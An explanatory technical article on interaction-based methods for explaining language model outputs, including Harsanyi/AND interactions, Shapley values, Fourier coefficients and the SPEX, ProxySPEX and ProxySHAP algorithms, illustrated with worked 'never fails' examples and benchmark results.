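# Interaction-based explanations of how language models reason

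## What an interaction is and how it differs from other explanations

An interaction-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output through groups of things that affect it together, such as words in a prompt, documents returned by a search, components inside the network, or steps in a written argument. Each group gets a number for the part of the output that depends on the whole group being present, beyond what its members and smaller subgroups already account for. Much recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by arithmetic on billions of learned numbers. Nobody wrote those numbers as rules, so researchers can't look up the rule behind an answer and have to work out from other evidence what the answer depended on.

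Many explanation tools give each input word its own score. This is awkward for language, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a line from a film review as its running example, "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" are negative words separately, but together they express praise.

### Masking and the value function

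An analyst can measure what an output depends on by removing parts of the input and observing how the output changes. The analyst first chooses the units to keep or remove. In the review, the units are the six words, but they could also be whole sentences, documents or patches of an image. Masking a unit means removing it from the input or replacing it with a neutral stand-in, called the reference state. Kang and colleagues replace the word with a placeholder token. When "never" is masked, the sentence reads as a complaint, and the sentiment score changes from positive to negative. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists other stand-ins: a vector of zeros instead of the word's learned representation, a word from outside the model's vocabulary, or a feature's average over the training data. Different stand-ins can lead to different explanations.

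The analyst also needs a single number from the model for every set of units kept. The value function, written v, assigns these numbers. In a sentiment classifier, v can be the logit of the positive class, the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. A chatbot's reply is text, so it has to be converted into a number. Kang and colleagues record the reply to the full prompt and then measure how likely the model would be to produce that same reply from each masked prompt (the negative log-perplexity of the original output). An explanation built on this v concerns one particular wording, so a masked prompt that leads to the same answer in different words may count as a change.

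*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the choice of v matters more than any other choice in the procedure. Every later step only rearranges the values of v, so if v measures the wrong thing, no method of dividing credit can correct the error.

An input with n units has 2ⁿ sets of units to try. That means 64 sets for six words, a little over a million for twenty, and more than anyone could ever run for a thousand-word prompt.

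### One score per word

Single-feature attribution reduces those 2ⁿ values to n scores, one per unit. *ProxySPEX* (2025), the follow-up to SPEX, names SHAP and LIME as the widely used methods. LIME fits a short linear formula to the model's outputs on masked inputs. SHAP computes Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who do better together might split what they earn.

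For a Shapley value, treat each word as a player. Start with every player masked, bring them back one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. For a unit i in a set N of n units, this comes to

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big]$$

where T runs over the sets of units that might already be in place when i arrives.

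Now take "never" and "fails" as the only two units and leave the other four words where they are. Made-up values keep the sums short:

| Words kept | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 |
| both | 2 |

The two words can be added in either order. Adding "never" first changes the score from 0 to −1, and adding it second changes the score from −2 to 2, a gain of 4. Its Shapley value is the average of −1 and 4, which is 1.5. Adding "fails" changes the score by −2 when it comes first and by 3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The two values add up to 2, the full change in score from neither word to both, as Shapley values always do.

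Both scores are positive, yet each word alone lowers the sentiment. Kang and colleagues show the same pattern for attribution methods that score words one at a time, which credit positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". These scores follow from how Shapley values are defined. A Shapley value averages a word's effect over contexts, and here each word lowers the sentiment in one context and raises it by more in the other. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) had already pointed out for games in general, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, that the Shapley value measures the average worth a player adds but does not explain why a player's value is large.

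Suppose a second classifier scores "never" alone at 1.5, "fails" alone at 0.5 and both together at 2. Its Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, the same as the first classifier's. Someone who had only the Shapley values would expect deleting "never" to leave a score of 0.5 in either classifier, but in the first it leaves −2.

### The AND interaction

The way out is to keep separate accounts for single words and for groups of words. The AND interaction of a set of units S is

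$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The sum runs over every subset T of S, from the empty set up to S itself, and |S| is the number of units in S, also called the order of the interaction. A subset counts with a plus sign when it lacks an even number of the units in S, and with a minus sign when it lacks an odd number. For the review:

- I(never) = −1 − 0 = −1
- I(fails) = −2 − 0 = −2
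- I(never, fails) = 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 5

So each word alone lowers the model's output, but the two together add a joint effect of 5, which more than offsets both decreases. Il Idrissi and colleagues also give a recursive form of the definition, which may be easier to remember. The joint effect of a group is the group's value minus the effects of all its smaller subgroups. Here the effects of the single words add up to −3 and the model gives the pair a value of 2, so the joint effect is 5.

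The name AND refers to the way the terms add up again. To recover v for any masked version of the input, add the interactions of all the groups that are fully present:

$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}I(S)$$

Deleting "never" removes both its own −1 and the pair's 5, leaving −2, which matches the model's output. The full list of interactions therefore contains the same information as the full table of v. Splitting each group's interaction equally among its members also gives the Shapley values: −1 + 5/2 = 1.5 for "never" and −2 + 5/2 = 0.5 for "fails". Both scores are positive, even though each word's own effect is negative, because each score includes half of the pair's 5.

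For three units i, j and k, the formula takes the interaction of i and j when k is present and subtracts their interaction when k is absent. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal warn in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that a result of zero rules out a simultaneous effect of all three units, but pairs among them may still interact strongly.

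In real models, joint effects can be large or small. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) analyzed a sentiment model's prediction for "That was not bad". Word-by-word relevance was high for both "not" and "bad". When they broke the prediction down by groups of words, the two words had high relevance together, but each had little without the other. In the made-up "never fails" example, each word alone has a clear effect in the wrong direction, yet a heat map with two bright words would fit both cases. When the same method was applied to a photograph of a face, the mouth mattered a good deal without the eyes, and their joint effect was small.

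### Synergy and redundancy

An interaction is positive when a group raises the score by more than its parts would suggest (synergy) and negative when it adds less (redundancy). Let v be 1 when a model can answer a question and 0 when it cannot. If one document names the singer of a song and another gives that singer's birthplace, the model needs both to answer where the song's singer was born, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If each document states the answer, either is enough, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) compares the positive case to taking a minimum, where the weakest element determines the result, and the negative case to taking a maximum, where one strong element is enough. Some later work represents substitutable evidence with a separate term, the OR interaction.

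Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, also apply the terms "redundancy" and "synergy" to training data. Here a unit is a training example, and removing it means training without it. For an image classifier's classification of a horse picture, they found a redundant cluster of dog photographs with similar silhouettes. For a car picture, they found a synergy between a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle, each of which shares a different trait with the pictured car.

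When the single effects are negative, a positive interaction can indicate redundancy. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives the example of "bad" and "awful" in one hostile review. If each word alone scores −2 and the two together score −3, because the second word adds little to the first, the interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = 1. It is positive even though the words are redundant. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of Boston house prices. Where the predicted price was below average, the single effects were negative and the pairwise effects positive, and they interpreted most of the influential pairs as substitutes, probably because the features are correlated.

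So an interaction's sign has to be interpreted together with the single effects. When two words repeat each other, the interaction can cancel at most the smaller of their two effects, which happens when the second word adds nothing. The two words in "never fails" also have negative effects, but the interaction of 5 more than cancels both and makes the total positive, which repetition could not do.

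Interactions among larger groups are even harder to interpret. Let v be 1 when at least two of three documents are present, as in a majority vote, and 0 otherwise. Each single document then has an interaction of 0, each pair has 1, and the trio has 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss this function and call the −2 non-intuitive. The three pair interactions add up to 3, but the score with all three documents is only 1, so the trio's interaction has to be −2 to correct the total. Adding a third document to a pair does no harm, since the score stays at 1.

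### Where the idea comes from

The formula comes from economics, where John Harsanyi published it in 1963 as the "dividend" of a coalition, meaning what a group of players earns beyond the earnings of the smaller groups inside it. Il Idrissi and colleagues also credit him with showing that sharing all dividends equally gives the Shapley value. Some papers on neural networks therefore call the same quantity a Harsanyi interaction, while others, such as *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), call it an AND interaction.

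In 1972 Guillermo Owen proposed an interaction index for pairs of players. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later while working on decisions that weigh several criteria, and Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups. In 1999 Grabisch and Roubens derived such indices from axioms and wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before. Fujimoto and colleagues later credited Owen with proposing the idea first.

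Unlike Harsanyi's dividend, these indices also measure an interaction when other words in the text are present. If all six words of the review are units, the dividend of "never" and "fails" compares versions of the sentence in which the other four words are masked. The Shapley interaction index, Grabisch's extension, makes the same comparison for every possible selection of the other words and averages the results. Fujimoto and colleagues treat the dividend as the special case of such an average in which all the weight goes to the comparison with the other words masked.

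Around 2018, researchers began studying interactions in neural networks that read text. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries an internal state along. Without masking any words, the method splits this state into a part due to a chosen phrase and a remainder due to everything else. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the split is only approximate because words combine nonlinearly. The method assigns the effects of interactions between the phrase and its surroundings to the remainder.

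Dhamdhere and colleagues returned to game theory for their Shapley-Taylor index, which lets the analyst fix a maximum order, such as pairs, and requires the scores to add up to the model's output. The older Shapley interaction index doesn't meet that requirement. For example, if a model adds a bonus c only when three features are all present, Shapley-Taylor gives each of the three pairs c/3, for a total of c. The older index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2.

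Dhamdhere and colleagues then tried their index on a sentiment network and a hundred film reviews. The negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" had an interaction worth 78% of the total change in score. Some pairs had less to do with grammar. In "A crisp psychological drama", the words "A" and "crisp" had an interaction worth 48%, although "A" had almost no effect by itself. Their explanation is that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review, which "A" marks. This is plausible, but the 48% is evidence only that the two words count for more together.

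Archipelago, a framework by Tsang and colleagues, finds interactions and scores them in separate steps. To find interactions, it tests each pair of words twice, once with the rest of the text in place and once with the rest masked, and then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. To score a group, it takes v with only that group present and subtracts v with everything masked. This gives −3 for "bad" and "awful", and 2 for "never fails", where the AND interaction gives 5. The score of 2 measures the effect of the whole phrase, which is probably what most readers want to know. Testing whether the model handles negation requires the AND interaction of 5, which measures the effect of combining the words.

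### Four kinds of explanation

Interaction analysis sits beside other ways of explaining an LLM, and they differ most in what they accept as evidence.

Single-feature attribution and interaction analysis both use a model's outputs on masked inputs. Neither requires access to the inside of the model, so both can work on commercial systems whose weights are secret; Kang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-4o mini. A word's own score measures how much the word affects the output, averaged over contexts. Its interactions also show which other words it acts together with, which is the information needed to predict what happens when several words are masked at once.

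Research on internal representations and circuits examines the inside of the model. Work on representations looks for information in the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Work on circuits looks for a set of components and connections that carries out some behaviour, and tests the candidate by switching off or altering components. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes a medical example in which a BERT-type language model reads pathology reports and predicts the primary Gleason score, a grade for prostate cancer. A method called CD-T adapts contextual decomposition to transformers, the kind of network behind today's LLMs. It uses a collection of reports to extract a stable circuit of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and then lists the words these heads attend to most. Urologists reviewed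 the results, which highlighted diagnostically relevant criteria and helped them tell better models from worse ones.

Sanchez and Yu are still not satisfied with either CD-T or SPEX, although Yu co-authored both. CD-T's circuit of heads describes how computation flows, but they see no clear evidence that clinicians can consistently get from that description to a diagnostic rationale. They criticize SPEX at least as strongly. Boolean combinations of words remain difficult for researchers to interpret, they write, and the human annotations used to check SPEX were a flat list without combinations. On their five-tier scale, SPEX gets no credit for giving different users a stable, shared understanding, while CD-T gets partial credit. Neither method has led to a new prediction that someone then tested.

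A model can also write out its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that do so because the prompt asks them to think step by step from models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to do it unasked. Its example asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of his 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. When the prompt includes a worked solution, the model writes the steps 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4, but when the prompt includes only an answer, the model writes only 4. Readers can check the steps, but if the model can reach the answer without writing them, their presence does not prove that the answer came from them. Kang and colleagues similarly object that a rationalization is another output of the model, with the same limitations as any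 other. Researchers can test how much the written steps affect the answer.

| Explanation | Evidence | Question | Example, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature attribution | Outputs on masked inputs | How much does each unit count on average? | SHAP scores for the words of a prompt to GPT-4o mini (Butler and colleagues) |
| Interaction analysis | Outputs on masked inputs | Which units count together, and by how much? | SPEX on questions that need facts from several documents (Kang and colleagues) |
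| Representations and circuits | Activations, and interventions on components | What information is inside, and which parts carry out the behaviour? | CD-T on pathology reports (Sanchez and Yu) |
| Written reasoning | Text the model produces | What steps does the model put forward for its answer? | Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 (Wang and colleagues) |

### Three senses of transparency

All of this work is meant to make models more transparent, which can mean at least three things: knowing which inputs matter jointly, knowing which internal parts work jointly, or knowing the steps of the computation (what the model computes first and how it uses the result).

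Given a value function and a reference state, an interaction directly measures joint dependence on inputs. It can do the same for internal parts of the model, because the units in the formula don't have to be words. The taxonomy in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a method that computes Shapley values for single neurons, and Butler and colleagues remove attention heads and look for interactions among them.

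Interactions do not identify the steps a model takes to reach its output. Suppose two programs score the review. One stores a list of scores: −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 2 for the phrase "never fails". The other stores scores only for the two words, but when "never" comes before a verb, it ignores the score of "never" and multiplies the verb's score by −1, so the pair also gets 2. Both programs produce the same four values of v and therefore the same interactions: −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 5 for the pair. We can't tell from these interactions whether a program looks up the phrase or applies negation.

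Writers on attribution usually count implementation invariance as a virtue. It requires that two models with identical outputs receive identical scores. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists SHAP and the Shapley interaction index as satisfying this requirement, but not contextual decomposition, which works on internal states. The requirement is sensible if the aim is to describe what a model responds to, but it means that we can't infer a model's computation from a single set of scores.

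Some descriptions of interaction results are stronger than this justifies. Kang and colleagues present their explanations as demonstrating "abstract reasoning" in GPT-4o mini, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) treats interactions as "primitive inference patterns" of an LLM. Both phrases suggest that the model reasons in steps, but a list of interactions for one prompt supports the weaker claim that certain words jointly affect the output.

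More prompts can help distinguish the two programs. On "never disappoints", the program with the rule flips the score of "disappoints" and produces a strong positive interaction. The one with the list has no entry for the phrase, so it adds up the scores of the single words and produces no interaction. Interactions from many inputs can therefore favour one account of the steps over another, provided that someone has first proposed the accounts and worked out which interactions each would produce.

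## Finding the words and sentences an answer depends on

Comparing interactions across many prompts is practical only if analyzing each prompt takes little computation, but the formulas so far require the model's output on every masked version of the input. In 2025 a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, published two algorithms, SPEX and ProxySPEX, that need only a tiny fraction of those versions. Kang and colleagues tried SPEX on film reviews and on two collections of questions about written passages, HotpotQA and DROP.

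### Why listing every interaction fails

The usual shortcut is to ignore large groups. If no interaction involves more than d units, the number of candidates grows roughly like nᵈ instead of 2ⁿ. Twenty words have only 190 pairs, but a 1,000-word review still has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Older methods such as Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf fit a formula with a separate term for every candidate, so they become unusable as the number of candidates grows. The standard benchmarks for such methods stop at about 20 units. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Faith-Banzhaf could run only on reviews of at most 15 words when it included groups of up to four words. The limit rose to 31 words with groups of up to three, and to 63 with pairs.

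SPEX instead assumes sparsity, meaning that few of the candidate interactions are large. If only a hundred or so matter, a method that can find them doesn't need to measure every candidate. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption with measurements on LLMs, where a small fraction of interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero. SPEX also assumes that each large interaction involves few units.

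### Fourier coefficients

SPEX does not look for AND interactions directly. It describes the value function through Fourier coefficients, one for each set of units S:

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(T)$$

Here T runs over all possible sets of kept units. A value v(T) counts with a plus sign if T contains an even number of the units in S, and with a minus sign if it contains an odd number. The made-up values for "never fails" were 0 with neither word, −1 with "never", −2 with "fails" and 2 with both, so

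- F(∅) = (0 − 1 − 2 + 2)/4 = −0.25
- F(never) = (0 + 1 − 2 − 2)/4 = −0.75
- F(fails) = (0 − 1 + 2 − 2)/4 = −0.25
- F(never, fails) = (0 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.25

The same signs can be used to recover v from the coefficients. When both words are present, the two single-word coefficients change sign, and the sum is −0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2, which matches the original value of v for both words.

The coefficients are harder to read than AND interactions. F(∅) is the average of v over all masks. A single word's coefficient has to be multiplied by −2 to give the word's average effect, which is 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails". (With only two units these are also the Shapley values.) But they contain the same information, and Kang and colleagues derive the conversion:

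$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)$$

For the pair this is 4 × 1.25 = 5, and for "never" it is −2 × (−0.75 + 1.25) = −1, the AND interactions from before. They derive similar formulas for Shapley values and most other indices. (The short conversion table in their paper omits the factor −2 for Shapley values, but the full derivation includes it.)

The detour through Fourier coefficients reduces the effect of noise. Real outputs never fit a short formula exactly, and the many tiny interactions it omits disturb every measured value. Suppose an input has ten words and each value of v carries an independent error of about 0.1. The AND interaction of all ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 values, so its error is about 3.2. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 1,024 values, so its error is about 0.003. For a pair of words, the AND formula uses only four values, but the error is still 0.2.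 If no larger group matters, multiplying the pair's Fourier coefficient by 4 gives the same interaction with an error of about 0.0125.

The Fourier functions are orthonormal, which here means that the squared errors in the coefficients add up to the average squared error in v. Small errors in the outputs therefore cause only small errors in the coefficients, and leaving out a coefficient adds exactly its square to the average squared error. Neither property is guaranteed for the AND functions, because they overlap.

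Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which several of them had designed to search for AND interactions, failed in practice because it amplified noise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* still recommends an algorithm of this kind, the sparse Möbius transform, as a practical way to handle large models. Its complexity is about nK log n when only K interactions matter. That figure assumes the other interactions are absent, but in a real model they are only small.

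### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

To build its masks, SPEX first gives each unit a random code of b bits, eight in the main experiments. Each of the 256 eight-bit patterns defines one mask, which keeps a unit if the number of positions where both its code and the pattern have a 1 is odd. The analyst runs the model on the input under each mask and applies the Fourier formula to the 256 results.

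Each of the 256 output numbers is the sum of the Fourier coefficients of many sets of units. Two sets contribute to the same sum when adding the codes of the units in each set, bit by bit without carrying, gives the same result.

We can show this by hand with "never fails". If both words have the one-bit code 1, there are two patterns and so two masks, one that removes both words (v = 0) and one that keeps both (v = 2). The Fourier formula gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is F(∅) + F(never, fails), and (0 − 2)/2 = −1, which is F(never) + F(fails).

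If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one, and when a group contains one, the sum is close to that coefficient. The sum doesn't identify which set in the group the coefficient belongs to, so SPEX uses shifts to find out. A shift repeats all the masks but reverses the status of some chosen units, so that kept units become masked and masked units become kept. Reversing one unit changes the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it and leaves the others unchanged.

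When "never" is reversed in the example, the two masks keep only "never" (−1) and only "fails" (−2), and the sums become (−1 − 2)/2 = −1.5 and (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. Both sums have changed sign, so the dominant set in each group must contain "never". The actual values confirm this, since the pair's 1.25 outweighs the empty set's −0.25, and the −0.75 of "never" outweighs the −0.25 of "fails". Undoing the sign change and averaging each new sum with the original also gives the value of the dominant set, which for the pair is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. This small example uses all four possible masks, but long inputs need far fewer masks than the total possible.

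Reversing the units one by one would take n shifts. SPEX reverses carefully chosen combinations and needs only about t log n, where t is a setting explained below. The combinations come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. In digital communications, a transmitter adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct bits that arrive wrong. In SPEX, the set of units is the message, the sign changes are the check bits, and the small coefficients in the same group are the interference. Standard decoding recovers the set if the number of units in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues chose t = 5, so a set of three words can still be identified if two signs are wrong. They also use a decoder that takes into account how clear each sign is, which can sometimes correct more errors.

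Two large coefficients may still end up in one group. SPEX therefore runs the whole procedure three times with different random codes, since two coefficients that share a group under one coding will probably be in different groups under another. When SPEX decodes a coefficient in any coding, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding group in all three. This can leave only one large coefficient in a group that had two, which makes the group decodable. This process, called message passing, repeats until nothing more can be decoded.

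The result is a surrogate, a short formula built from the coefficients found:

$$\hat v(T)=\sum_{S\in K}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,\hat F(S)$$

K is the list of decoded sets. The surrogate predicts the model's output on any mask, including the huge majority that nobody has tried.

With its main settings, SPEX needs 31,488 model calls (runs of the model on one masked input) for an input of 93 to 215 units. This is 3 codings × 41 sets of masks (the original and 40 shifted copies) × 256 masks per set. *ProxySPEX* gives a figure of about 20,000 calls for 100 units. The count under SPEX's main settings grows slowly with input length, reaching 43,008 for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 units. All the calls can run in parallel because SPEX fixes its masks in advance.

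### Results on reviews and passages

For sentiment, Kang and colleagues used 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words and a DistilBERT model (a small language model from 2019) already fine-tuned as a classifier. The units were words, and v was the logit of the positive class. They also used about 100 examples each from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, whose questions need operations such as counting, adding or sorting over a paragraph. The units were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP. For both datasets, they measured how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, was to repeat its original answer.

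They then used R² to compare each method's predictions with the model's actual outputs on 10,000 new random masks per example. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a formula that always predicts the average output gets 0.

| Data | Units | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best older interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 | too slow |
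| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | too slow |

On short inputs, SPEX has no real advantage over the older interaction methods, and Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to three was more accurate on HotpotQA passages of 16 to 31 sentences. But SPEX still works on longer inputs, where the only remaining alternatives give each unit a single score. On those inputs, it scored 0.09 to 0.21 higher than LIME in the rows above, but only 0.05 higher on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words.

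SHAP scores very poorly at predicting outputs on random masks, but Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values only have to add up to the output on the full input. Whether predicting outputs on random masks is the right test of an explanation is a separate question.

Even for the longest reviews, the surrogates averaged about 82 coefficients, fewer than one per word, and still predicted better than LIME. This supports the sparsity assumption, but SPEX sorts everything into 768 groups and reports only what it can decode, so it would return a short list even for a model with thousands of small interactions. An R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variation unexplained, and some of that could well come from interactions too small or too numerous to decode.

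A surrogate can predict well and still identify the wrong sentences. HotpotQA can be used to check for this because people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated what share of the sentences in them were marked. They compared SPEX with Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, using groups of up to three sentences. SPEX led by 6 to 9 percentage points at all three budgets, from 1,344 to 21,504 calls, and came close to its best score with few calls.

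The rates are modest (the chart's axis is marked up to 30%), partly because of how they are measured. If people marked two sentences, only three sets consist entirely of marked sentences (each sentence alone, and the pair), so a list of ten interactions can't score 100%. Even allowing for that, many of the strongest interactions must involve sentences that a person would not have needed.

In an example that shows the method at its best, the question is what day of the week a magazine comes out, and the only clue to which magazine is that it nominated the actor George Rainsford for a Best Actor award in 2017. Among 128 sentences, one mentions his nomination at the TV Choice Awards, another describes *TV Choice* as a weekly listings magazine, and another says it goes on sale every Tuesday. SPEX ranked these three, which were the marked sentences, highest of the 341,376 possible groups of three.

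This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the three sentences together. If the answer had come only from training, masking them would probably have made little difference. The interaction is consistent with the model going from the actor to the magazine and then to the day, as a person would, but also with it matching "TV Choice" and "every" to words in the question all at once.

### ProxySPEX and hierarchy

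Twenty thousand calls is a lot for one explanation, particularly with a large model. *ProxySPEX* reduces the number by using another regularity, that large Fourier coefficients tend to come in hierarchies. If a set of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs and single words inside it usually do too.

The paper measures this with the Direct Subset Rate. It lists the sets with the k largest coefficients, removes one unit at a time from each set, and checks whether the smaller set is also in the list. For example, the top four might be the empty set, "never", "fails" and the pair "never, impress". Removing "impress" from the pair leaves "never", which is in the list, but removing "never" leaves "impress", which isn't, so the pair scores one half. "Never" and "fails" each score 1 because removing the only word leaves the empty set, which is in the list. The empty set scores 1 by convention.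 The rate is the average of the four scores, 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

To measure the rate on real models, the researchers took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX on each until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9. The Direct Subset Rate was above 80% for every list length they tried. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller subset to be in the list, fell somewhat as the list grew but remained high. The tests used DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Neither model generates text, so the result supports the paper's general statement about LLMs less strongly than the same result on text-generating models would.

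Some of the hierarchy also comes from using Fourier coefficients. When a model needs two documents to answer, as in the question about the singer's birthplace, the only nonzero AND interaction is between the two documents, with a value of 1. But the Fourier coefficients are 0.25 for the empty set, −0.25 for each document and 0.25 for the pair, so they form a perfect hierarchy. A high Direct Subset Rate is useful for choosing a search method, but it doesn't mean that single words or documents have any effect by themselves.

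ProxySPEX uses decision trees to exploit the hierarchy. It masks units at random many times, records the model's output each time, and fits gradient-boosted trees to these records. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one word is present, then splits each group by another word, and so on until it reaches a predicted output. Boosting adds many such trees together, each trained to correct the errors left by the previous ones. At each step, the fitting algorithm picks the split that reduces the error most. It will therefore find the interaction between "never" and "fails" if splitting on "never" alone already reduces the error, which is usually the case when interactions are hierarchical.

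The next step is to read Fourier coefficients off the trees. For example, suppose a tree splits on "never" and then on "fails" and predicts the four values exactly. In the half where "never" is missing, the predictions are 0 without "fails" and −2 with it. Their average, −1, is the coefficient of the empty set within that half, and half their difference, 1, is the coefficient of "fails". In the half where "never" is present, the same calculations give 0.5 for the empty set and −1.5 for "fails". Averaging each coefficient across the two halves gives −0.25 for both the empty set and "fails", and halving the differences gives −0.75 for "never" and 1.25 for the pair. These are the same four coefficients as before.

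Boosted trees can produce a huge number of coefficients, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. On the sentiment and captioning tasks, about 200 were enough to predict as well as the full list. An optional last step re-estimates the remaining coefficients by regression if this reduces cross-validation error.

The researchers tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA passages of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. They compared it with SPEX and with LASSO, a linear formula with one weight per unit and a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For n units, the budgets ranged from 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 units. The paper is inconsistent about the question-answering model, which is listed as 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama in the main text and a 3-billion-parameter version in the appendix.

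ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and it kept improving with more calls after LASSO levelled off. With so few calls, SPEX was at best about as faithful as LASSO. ProxySPEX needed roughly a tenth as many calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness, which would mean around 2,000 for 100 units. It was only about three times as fast with DistilBERT and five times as fast with the larger CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be greater for models that take longer per call.

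The researchers also used each method to choose a few units whose removal would change the output most. Removing the units ProxySPEX chose had a larger effect than removing LASSO's on all four datasets. Removal is a useful second test because a method can predict the output well on average without identifying particular influential words. They also applied the same procedure to attention heads.

### Limits and faster methods

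Kang and colleagues write that SPEX can fail when the value function isn't sparse, and that even its reduced number of calls may be too many for slow or expensive models. *ProxySPEX* adds that trees do worse when large interactions have no large subsets. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either word leaves an average of 0.5 on both sides, so neither split looks useful and the tree may never find the pair. The trees also did badly on an artificial function that the researchers built from ten random sets of five units, with no smaller sets. SPEX remains useful in such cases because it doesn't need a hierarchy.

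Both papers also say that the results are hard to read. A list of 200 coefficients for one film review is much shorter than a list of 2ⁿ values, but someone still has to work out what the entries have in common.

Reading Fourier coefficients off a tree of depth d can take up to about 4ᵈ steps, or about a million for a depth of ten. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) argue that this forces ProxySPEX to truncate, which makes it less accurate. Even when the coefficients are read exactly, the interactions describe the trees rather than the model, so the explanation will be wrong where the trees predict badly.

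ProxySHAP also fits trees but computes the interactions directly from the leaves. In the "never fails" tree, the leaf with "never" present and "fails" absent has the value −1, so it contributes −1 to the AND interaction of "never" and +1 to that of the pair. The leaf with only "fails" has the value −2, so it contributes −2 to "fails" and +2 to the pair. The leaf with both words has the value 2 and contributes +2 to the pair. The pair's total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Each interaction takes only one pass over the leaves, however deep the tree is, and weighted versions of the same sum give Shapley and Banzhaf interactions.

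ProxySHAP can then correct for the trees' mistakes. The difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions is itself a value function, so ProxySHAP can estimate its interactions from the same masked outputs and add them to those of the trees. This reliably improves single-unit scores. For larger groups the estimate gets noisier, and its variance can grow like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of calls, where n is the number of units and k is the group size. For groups of three among 100 units, nᵏ⁻¹ is 10,000. Thies and colleagues found that the correction often made estimates for larger groups worse, and they recommend it mainly for inputs of fewer than 30 units. On a long prompt the trees' mistakes therefore go uncorrected, so the objection Thies and colleagues raise to ProxySPEX partly applies to ProxySHAP too.

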